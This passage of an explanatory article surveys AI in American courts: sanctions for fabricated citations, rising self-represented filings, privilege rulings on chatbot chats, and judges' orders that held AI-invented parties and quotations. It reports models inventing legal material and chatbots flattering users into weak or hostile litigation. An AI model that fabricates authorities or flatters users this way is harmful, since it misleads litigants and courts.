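| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Lewis v. Eagle County* (Colorado, 2025) | Cited four invented cases and misdescribed four others | $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them | $110,204 |
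| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Gave evasive answers about using AI | $2,500 fine |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct a filing without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.

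Most lawyers on the list fared much better. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Even if no lawyer received both, more than half received neither. Judges on the same court can also disagree about sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the Seventh Circuit found a brief full of errors. The majority only urged the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, found "an astonishing number" of false citations and wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

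### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The growth in cases suggests they have done little. When *Mata* was news, Willison hoped the story would spread widely enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance and that the problem was "getting worse—not better."

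But this growth is weak evidence, because use of the tools grew as well. In a survey Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates, students who work at law firms between terms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings grew faster than fabrications, then fabrications per filing fell, and penalties may have helped. Charlotin also started collecting cases only in 2025, so he probably missed more of the early ones.

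Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a somewhat better test of whether penalties deter. Lawyers risk fines, suspension and public embarrassment, whereas courts often let people without lawyers off with a warning. If penalties worked well, the lawyers' share of the cases should have dropped as the penalties became known. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented litigants, so lawyers accounted for 42 percent. A year later Vaquill counted 587 and 885, and lawyers made up about 40 percent of the cases added in between. There is little sign of a strong deterrent effect, although lawyers may have taken up AI faster than litigants did that year, which would hide one.

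Lawyers who repeat the mistake are even harder to reconcile with deterrence. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, an Alabama lawyer promised not to do it again, then cited more invented cases at the end of his next sentence, according to a state supreme court justice's opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer in New York's *LeTennier* case filed appeal papers with 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. Masnick describes an American advocacy group whose lawyers filed a corrected brief in 2026 that contained more fake cases. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days.

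A penalty can deter only people who know they are taking a risk, and most of these lawyers seem to have believed that their citations were real. Courts also base much of the penalty on how a lawyer behaves after the error is found. The Fifth Circuit told the lawyer in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. These rulings give lawyers a strong reason to confess quickly once someone finds an error, but they add less to the incentive to check citations before filing.

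Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline in 2026. The constant share of lawyers fits his explanation, since a better chatbot helps everyone who uses it, whether or not they fear a penalty. But better tools are likely to eliminate invented cases first, and those are the errors that judges and opponents find most easily. A misread precedent is much less likely to lead to a ruling that Charlotin could add to his list, so his count could fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

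## What changes when people without lawyers argue through a chatbot?

Self-represented litigants account for most of the American rulings on fabricated citations, but chatbots' larger effect may be on how many people sue. Few people without legal training could write a federal complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, but a chatbot can produce a passable draft in minutes, often for free.

### More people are suing on their own

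Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of these cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release, but rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an annual average of 23,210 before 2023. A second set of federal records shows a similar rise, from roughly 14 percent to 20 percent. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number about doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell.

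Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only self-represented plaintiffs, in about 2.8 million filings since fiscal 2008. They brought 11.33 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent after it. Both studies use the Federal Judicial Center's case records, so their agreement checks the arithmetic more than it independently confirms the finding. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share had been growing by 0.08 percentage points a year, then began growing by about 3 points a year, with no sudden jump in late 2022. It reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. A technology that people take up gradually would produce that kind of curve.

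Shah and Levy expected AI to matter most where writing the complaint is most of the work, and they set out why in a small model. People who sue hire a lawyer if the price, *p*, is lower than the value they put on having one, meaning the better result they expect plus the effort they save. A tool that helps them write their own complaint lowers that value by some amount, *a*. The people who now sue alone instead are those who used to value a lawyer at between *p* and *p* + *a*, so

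rise in self-represented share ≈ *a* × *f*(*p*),

where *f*(*p*) measures how many people were close to the point of indifference.

To test this, Shah and Levy split 86 types of case according to how often people had sued without a lawyer before AI. The high group includes civil rights (51 percent), foreclosure (31 percent) and employment discrimination (18 percent). The low group includes insurance, product liability and patents, all at 5 percent or less. After 2022 the self-represented share rose sharply in the high group and barely changed in the low one. They call the groups "simple" and "complex", though they didn't sort cases by difficulty. The labels still fit fairly well, because the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for the kinds of case that make up 63 percent of the simple group, and for none of those in the complex group.

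Vermont had about 45 self-represented cases a year until 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all of the new ones came from immigrants asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide a delayed application. A popular Reddit guide described how its writer had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. Vermont does not account for the national trend, since without it the national share of self-represented cases in 2024 would have been only half a percentage point lower.

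### What the 158 percent figure measures

Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million entries in court dockets, the official logs that list each motion, response, order and scheduling notice in a case. In the 54 federal trial courts with full records, self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than such cases did on average before AI.

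This figure reflects both more entries per case and more cases. The average case had 23.3 entries, up 38 percent from 16.9. Since total entries were 2.58 times the old level, this implies about 87 percent more cases per court, so most of the extra load came from more people suing. The figure also covers only one recent quarter, while the average increase since late 2022 was 64 percent. It doesn't measure how much the litigants themselves wrote, because the log includes what opponents and judges filed in reply and counts a one-line notice the same as a fifty-page motion. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew longer, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI to write too.

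So far the courts have kept up. Self-represented cases end within 180 days about as often as they did before the pandemic. But Congress has added few judges in decades, and the extra docket entries must take up the time of judges or their staff.

### How researchers detect AI writing

Neither study observed anyone using a chatbot. Shah and Levy drew 200 random federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests that false alarms are rare on legal text. It flagged 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 documents a year, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13 and 24 percent. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and the public archive it came from has relatively few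 complaints from people without lawyers.

Cohen-Sasson studied only complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, 12,842 of them in civil rights and other statutory cases, and scored each for sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and varied vocabulary. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracts the share of older complaints that crossed the same threshold. By this measure, 13.9 percent of complaints written without a court form since ChatGPT's release look AI-drafted, compared with 4.3 percent of those on court forms, which leave less room for free writing. Both methods miss people who ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves.

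### Did AI cause the rise?

Both papers acknowledge that they can't prove ChatGPT caused the increase, because everyone with an internet connection got access to it at the same time, leaving no comparable group without it. Shah and Levy still call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, and critics have objected to that inference.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes for the rise in self-represented filings. One is household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, because people who fall behind on their bills can't afford lawyers. By the response's reading of Shah and Levy's own data, these filings rose 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes a similar argument in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom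 Success*, citing a rise of nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, long before chatbots. The other proposed cause is that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights staff shrank.

Shah and Levy can answer the economic explanation fairly well. Debt trouble mostly gets people sued, yet the number of federal defendants without lawyers fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. This is not conclusive, because most debt suits are in state courts. But Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived because they were poor fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, which would be surprising if hardship were driving the surge. The agencies' retreat could explain part of the jump in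 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent by September 2024, four months before the change of administration.

Other evidence that AI caused the growth in filings is weaker than it looks. The growth was largest in "simple" cases, but Georgetown Law points out that those are also the cases that poorer people bring. Filings passed their earlier peak in all but six states, but a recession would affect every state too. Georgetown Law's criticism of the detector is less convincing. It describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, though not all were. It also warns that detectors miss paraphrased AI text, which would mean the true share is higher than the detector found.

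AI has very probably brought some new plaintiffs to court, but nobody has measured how many. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, an increase equal to about 35 percent of the later cases. Cohen-Sasson's net share of AI-style complaints, with court forms included, is 9.8 percent. If that share held across all types of case, and nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, a rough calculation suggests they would account for a little over a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from other causes or from people whose use of AI left no trace in the text.

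### Why a fluent complaint can still fail

If AI drafting helped people win, AI-style complaints should do better than others from the same period. Cohen-Sasson compared the two groups, leaving out complaints on court forms.

| | AI-style complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's name is new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
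| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The win rates provide almost no evidence, because only 47 of the AI-style cases reached a judgment for either side and plaintiffs won three of them. The gap in dismissals is better supported, though timing may explain part of it. Cohen-Sasson could compare only cases that had ended, and AI-style complaints tend to be newer. Recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick ones, and early dismissal is one of the quickest ways for a case to end.

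Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. A gap of 7.5 points in roughly a sixth of cases is compatible with this, since it would move the overall rate by only about one point.

A well-written complaint can still fail because it is filed in the wrong court or names the wrong defendant. Federal courts mostly hear claims under federal law, or claims for more than $75,000 between people from different states. A tenant with an ordinary dispute with a landlord in the same town belongs in state court, and a federal judge has to dismiss the case however well the chatbot argued it. Phyllis Anderson sued under Title VII, which makes the employer liable, and American appeal courts generally do not allow claims under it against individual managers. If she had sued the four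 committeemen instead of the city, a vivid account of their bias would not have saved her case.

Judges also want facts in a complaint, because at this stage they ask whether the events it describes, if true, would plausibly break the law. Cohen-Sasson suggests that language models are better at writing fluent prose full of citations than at telling one person's story in the detail this test requires. A complaint needs few or no citations to precedent, so extra ones do little for the plaintiff, and any that the model invented can lead to sanctions.

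People without lawyers often don't tell the chatbot the facts of their case. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review by Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University of more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people put to a legal tool built on GPT-4. Seventy percent of the queries gave no facts. A lawyer would ask for them, but Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite research in which models filled in missing details with assumptions 41 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the standard legal tests can't show it, because experts write the questions and have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Lou and Shin argue that these tests measure the best a model can do, and that people without lawyers get something closer to its worst.

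Cohen-Sasson told Law360 that the labour of writing a complaint and a lawyer's frank advice not to sue used to stop weak cases. Chatbots remove the labour and, because they tend to agree with their users, may counteract the advice. In family disputes, this could do harm beyond the lost case. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the courts service in England and Wales, that flattering answers could make reasonable parents "intransigent" and help abusers produce convincing documents in bulk. A litigant who follows bad advice from a general chatbot currently has no redress.

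### Who gains and who pays

Some people have gained. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and more than 900 by mid-2025. Dismissals in the same group rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for every extra settlement. Nobody knows what the settlements were worth or how many of these people would have sued anyway, but several hundred more settlements a quarter is still a real benefit that the percentages don't show.

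Nan Zhong, a Google engineering manager, asked about 80 lawyers and organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son, and none was willing. According to Law360, he and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and part of one suit has survived a motion to dismiss. A defence lawyer told Law360 that another plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she wrote with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, though he thought a lawyer could have won her something.

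The opponent's lawyers had to read those complaints too, and their client presumably paid for it. Neither study measures that cost. Judges face longer filings as well as more of them. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court", and some courts now issue page limits and guidance for litigants without lawyers. Georgetown Law objects to describing these litigants as a burden, since they use the only help they can afford. That is a fair point about blame, but judges and opposing lawyers still have to read the filings.

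The federal figures may also leave out the courts where chatbots matter most. State and local courts handle over 90 percent of American civil cases, and about three-quarters of those cases involve someone without a lawyer, according to the research that Lou and Shin review. Many of these people are defendants. Companies that sue over debts often win because the defendant never responds, so a chatbot could change the result just by getting a debtor to file an answer on time, even a mediocre one. Georgetown Law cites evidence that the companies already use AI too.

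### Can an opponent read the conversations?

People tell a chatbot things they would tell a lawyer, including the weak points of their case. Two protections in American law might keep these conversations from the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026 two federal courts ruled on whether either applies to chatbots, and reached opposite results.

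In New York, Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the conversations when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them. The conversations were not confidential, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to others, including government authorities. They were not work product either, because that doctrine protects lawyers' thinking and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff added that the answer might have been different if they had.

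In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026) denied the request in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The federal civil rules protect what a party prepares for a lawsuit as well as what a lawyer prepares, and Warner was acting as both. Patti wrote that chatbots "are tools, not persons", and found that Warner had not given up the protection by typing into ChatGPT, because a litigant loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

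Later rulings in civil cases have followed *Warner*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado magistrate judge Maritza Braswell protected a self-represented litigant's use of AI. National Law Review reports that she distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, which a litigant without a lawyer cannot do. She also reasoned that courts hold people without lawyers to the same standards as everyone else, so they should give them the same protections, according to EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026). The litigant still had to name the tool (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). In June, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court refused to let a party obtain a self-represented opponent's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI (Mondaq, *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*). All of these are trial-court rulings, which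 do not bind other judges.

Together they may, oddly, give less protection to a person who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot privately than to a person with no lawyer. Roth and Wexler (2026) argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that *Heppner* is wrong on both points. Courts already extend privilege to outsiders whose help a client needs in order to talk to a lawyer, such as an interpreter, even when the client chose them. Privilege might therefore also cover a client who used a chatbot to organise the facts before a meeting. Roth and Wexler also argue that the federal rules protect a party's own preparation in criminal cases as well as civil ones. Their case is strongest for civil suits, where the rule's wording plainly covers parties. Rakoff answered that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over before trial, whereas agents had seized Heppner's documents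 under a search warrant.

A civil opponent has no such power, so criminal defendants face the greater risk. In another New York prosecution, *United States v. Kim*, the government defended a warrant served on OpenAI itself for the defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

Even litigants whose chatbot conversations are protected from disclosure may not be allowed to show a chatbot the evidence. In October 2025 the court in Warner's case barred the upload of confidential documents to any AI platform (Berman 2025, *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*). That restriction is hardest on the side with no staff to read the documents. The work product rule covers only what someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit, so an employee who spends months complaining to a chatbot about her boss before she thinks of suing would have a much weaker claim to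 keep those messages from his lawyers.

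## What happens when a judge's own ruling relies on a model?

On 23 July 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, each took one of their rulings off the public docket after lawyers found invented material in it. Both judges later acknowledged that someone in chambers had used an AI tool. These errors were in rulings that already bound the parties, whereas an invented case in a brief can be challenged by the other side before the judge rules.

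### The Mississippi restraining order

Wingate's case concerned House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. It bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training, keeping offices or courses that promote certain listed concepts, and giving preference by race or sex in hiring (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A school that breaks the law twice can lose its state funding. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025, and on 20 July Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly until the judge can hear fuller argument. Plaintiffs seeking one must show, among other things, that they will probably win and that waiting would cause them harm that a later judgment could not repair, so the judge's account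 of the facts matters even at this early stage.

Much of that account was false. The order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It also listed two officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. It stated, with no evidence in the record, that the law had caused three institutions to cancel DEI programmes, and it cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who do not appear in the record. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text, including "race or sex scapegoating" and "critical race theory".

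These errors fit the way language models write. "Race or sex scapegoating" is a term from an executive order that President Trump signed in 2020, and "critical race theory" is common in public debate about laws of this kind. A model describing such a law would be likely to use both phrases whether or not Mississippi's legislators had. Lawsuits against such laws also often include advocacy groups as plaintiffs and declarations from people the law affects, so a model could easily add those too.

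The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. A day later the court replaced the order with a corrected one, still dated 20 July. It told the lawyers that the original had contained "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The state then asked Wingate to explain the errors and to put the original back on the docket. It expected an appeal and argued that the appeal judges would need a complete record, News From The States reports.

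Wingate refused. He relied on a federal rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and reasoned that the correction had not affected the substance of the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. That reasoning is hard to accept. Judges normally use the rule for slips such as a wrong date or a miscopied sum, whereas cancelled programmes and sworn statements are the kind of evidence that could show harm to the plaintiffs. Wingate needed to reconsider the ruling once that evidence was gone, unless the ruling had never depended on it, in which case the reasons he had published were not the real ones.

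The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours. The name is plausible because that court decided several desegregation appeals involving Norfolk's school board in that period. Reporters at Mississippi Today could not find the case and published their doubts in July 2025, but the citation was still there when the order came up on appeal more than a year later. By then Wingate could no longer blame it on an unreviewed draft, because he had already corrected that draft once.

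### The New Jersey opinion

Neals was hearing a lawsuit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. He issued an opinion on 30 June 2025, and on 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Grassley (2025), in a letter to Neals, lists what they found. The opinion attributed two public statements to the company's side that it had never made, including that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to rulings that don't contain them, and said that judges had refused to dismiss certain earlier lawsuits when they had dismissed them.

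The last of these errors is the most worrying, because the company was asking Neals to dismiss the investors' suit. The false outcomes made it look as if other judges had allowed similar suits to go ahead, and the invented statements gave the investors more to complain about. In August Neals issued a new opinion refusing to dismiss the case. He may well have had good reasons, but a reader of the first opinion would have thought that precedent supported the investors more strongly than it did. The errors in *United States v. Farris* also all favoured one side, the lawyer's client. A judge's draft can be just as one-sided if it is written to reach a particular result, even though judges have no client.

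### What the two judges told the Senate

Wingate had declined in August to explain his order. The explanation came only after Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. Grassley (2025) set out four kinds of error in Wingate's order, and asked Neals whether anyone had used AI, who had reviewed the opinion and why it had vanished from the docket. The judges replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which runs the federal judiciary's administration. Wingate (2025) and Neals (2025) gave these accounts:

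| | Wingate | Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law clerk | A law school intern |
| Tool and purpose | Perplexity, to pull together public information on the docket for a draft | ChatGPT, for legal research |
| Was it allowed? | He mentioned no rule against it | No, under both his own policy and the law school's |
| How the ruling came out | Staff posted an early, unreviewed draft by mistake | Staff posted an early, unreviewed draft by mistake |
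| How the court marked the change | A docket entry | A docket entry, and a footnote in the new opinion |
| New chambers rules | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case | A written ban on generative AI in researching or drafting rulings |

Perplexity is a search product that bases its answers on web pages, so this is another case where retrieval did not stop a model from inventing material. Wingate said the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". That understates its role, because the clerk had it summarise the case file, and the summary apparently supplied the parties and the evidence. The summary did more damage than the legal research, and its errors would have been harder for outsiders to detect.

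The two letters share whole passages. Both judges called the ruling "a draft that should have never been docketed", and they used nearly identical terms to describe their review procedures, their care for the docket and their worry about misleading people without lawyers. The two offices may have worked from a shared draft, which would be ordinary in official correspondence but would make the letters weaker evidence than two independent accounts.

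The letters also leave out whether either judge read his ruling before issuing it, which is the fact that matters most for adjudication. Grassley had asked Neals to describe his own review of the opinion before it came out. If Wingate didn't read his order, a text that a clerk had assembled with a chatbot blocked a state law without the judge's approval of its contents. If he did, he missed errors that a comparison with the list of parties would have revealed. Neither judge said when he reached his decision, so nobody outside chambers can tell whether the drafts recorded a conclusion or helped to form one.

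Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he meant that staff had failed to confirm some information, as opposed to making errors in "core legal reasoning". His letter also contains a clerical error in the ordinary sense, twice giving the case number as 21-cv-417 instead of 25-cv-417. A footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals mistakenly names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case. People make slips like these without AI, and readers can see at once what the writer meant, but nobody could have worked out the true evidence in the Mississippi case from four declarations that did not exist.

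### Would the new chambers rules have worked?

Both chambers already had several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and both judges blamed the errors on drafts that had skipped these checks. A further review step helps only if staff cannot post a ruling without completing it. Wingate's second step, the printouts, is the better design for that reason. A clerk who has to attach a printout of every cited case will discover that an invented one can't be printed, which would have exposed *Cousins*. The judge also gets the real opinions along with the draft. The printouts don't catch invented plaintiffs or declarations, which the reviewing clerk has to check against the case file.

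Neals's written ban on generative AI makes misunderstandings less likely, but it does not help a judge notice when someone breaks it. His earlier ban was only oral, and the intern ignored both it and the law school's. Neals exempted ordinary research tools with AI built in, because staff can't avoid it, and mentioned that his own citation checker uses AI. An intern could therefore comply with the ban and still rely on AI-written text in a legal database.

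The Senate inquiry got answers that the parties' own requests had not, and it also raised concerns about unequal treatment. In *Farris* the lawyer lost the case and his fee. Grassley says in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a magistrate judge, in a case assigned to one of the two judges, had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief. He complained that some judges seem to think "accountability runs only one way". He credited both judges with taking corrective measures but wanted formal rules. The judiciary had only interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had sent out eight days after the two rulings were withdrawn.

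### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

After the restraining order, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is decided, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether a different judge should take over the case, according to News From The States. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. The question was hard to answer because Wingate had left no record of his reasoning from before his own clerk's draft.

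On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. In an opinion joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also objected to how the district court had handled the original order, and said the panel was lucky to have seen it at all. It had a copy only because the state had attached one to a later motion, as Arrington recounts.

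Appeal courts very rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for deciding whether to do it. Under the stricter one, it asks whether the judge would have trouble putting aside views that the appeal court has rejected, whether reassigning the case would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether starting again would waste too much effort. Under the other, it asks only whether an informed observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Smith found that Wingate's conduct met both tests.

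The accusation of bias is more doubtful than the finding of carelessness. Smith wrote that the lower court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently "to satisfy a policy agenda". Every false detail helped the plaintiffs, but carelessness is enough to explain that, because a clerk who asked a chatbot to draft an order in their favour would probably get such details without anyone intending to distort the case. Wingate's decision to keep the original out of public view is a better reason to doubt that the process looked fair, and it doesn't depend on guessing his motives.

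Wingate also could not treat the mistakes as someone else's. Under the reasoning in Phyllis Anderson's case, a draft becomes the court's own once the judge adopts it, and that should apply to Perplexity's text as much as to a lawyer's.

The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with only the opinion's last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case to a new trial judge. In a three-sentence concurrence, she added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as Title VII requires. Only the other two judges joined the criticism of Wingate and the ten pages of instructions on how his successor should read the law.

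The majority did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but it concluded that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. That error alone could justify vacating an injunction, so the plaintiffs might have lost this round even if no one had used AI. The fabrications, which were in the earlier restraining order, seem to have mattered most to the decision to change judges.

Robinson points out that the court imposed no sanction. An appeal court can reverse a judge but cannot fine one for a bad ruling, and complaints about judges' conduct go through a separate process. The consequences fell mainly on the plaintiffs. The blocked parts of the law can now take effect, according to *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (Bates, 2026), and the plaintiffs must make their arguments again before a new judge. Nothing in the published accounts suggests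 that their lawyers wrote any of the false material.

Neals kept his case, but the contrast is little evidence of how higher courts would view his opinion. In the federal system, a party can usually appeal an injunction at once, but a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the case ends. If Wingate's errors had been in a ruling like Neals's, the Fifth Circuit might not have seen them for years, or at all if the parties had settled.

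### Why some uses pass without complaint

Judges have used AI in rulings without anything like this reaction. The closest comparison is *VP Evans v HMRC*, a British tax dispute in which the tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, like Wingate's clerk, used a model to condense the file. Unlike the early adopters, he did this before deciding, but he disclosed it in the ruling, so the parties knew to look for any distortion of the evidence and could raise it on appeal.

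The Mississippi parties had no such notice and learned of the AI use three months after the order, from a letter in a senator's correspondence. The Fifth Circuit relied on the same letter to describe how the order came about. Most litigants can't find out this way, because a Senate committee chairman is unlikely to write to a judge about an eviction or an unpaid debt.

Deciding before consulting the model still makes its mistakes less likely to affect the result, but the judge also needs a way to prove the order of events. A short dated note of the decision, kept with the file, would serve the same purpose as the memorandum in Anderson's case and would have settled the question at the Fifth Circuit's hearing.

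Both chambers skipped the easiest safeguard, which was checking the ruling. The state attorney general's office found the errors in the Mississippi ruling in two days, and the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher found those in the New Jersey ruling in 22. Both had clients who wanted the rulings undone. As with errors in briefs, a litigant without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice them, and winners have no incentive to report them. Nobody knows how many orders contain undetected errors of this kind. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track even the incidents in which judges act on AI errors in parties' filings.

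How the two judges handled the flawed rulings afterwards also affected how much others could learn. Each removed the text so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it as law, a real risk given the legal databases' brief mistake over *Varghese*. But a watermark like Judge Castel's would warn people not to cite a withdrawn order while still letting them see what the court had first issued. In both cases the public could compare the versions only because a party had filed a copy. Neals's new opinion does acknowledge the earlier one in a footnote, although Grassley's letter stated that it did not. The footnote describes the first version as a "preliminary draft opinion" that the court issued inadvertently, but omits that a chatbot was involved and which quotations were false.

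## Do language models decide cases the way judges do?

The Mississippi litigation never established how far a chatbot had shaped the judge's decision. Finding out what a model would decide by itself is easier. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave language models two mock cases that American federal judges had already decided in experiments. Each judge had seen one of several versions of a case. The versions differed in some details that should alter the result under the law and in others that should not, such as how likeable a party was. A judge who responds only to the legal details is practising formalism. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to sympathy, morality and policy, whatever reasons they write down.

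### A car accident in eight versions

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide which state's law applied to a car accident in which a woman was severely injured while her friend was driving. An earlier ruling had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, while Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000. Each judge had to imagine taking over the case from a colleague who had fallen ill. The file contained the colleague's findings, a brief from each side, and the full text of every source the briefs cited.

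The case had eight versions, made by varying three details. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser test that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and two of its precedents applied the law of the state where both parties lived. The accident happened either in Kansas between two Nebraska residents or in Nebraska between two Kansas residents. Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. In each version, the researchers treated one state's law as correct, regardless of which party was more sympathetic.

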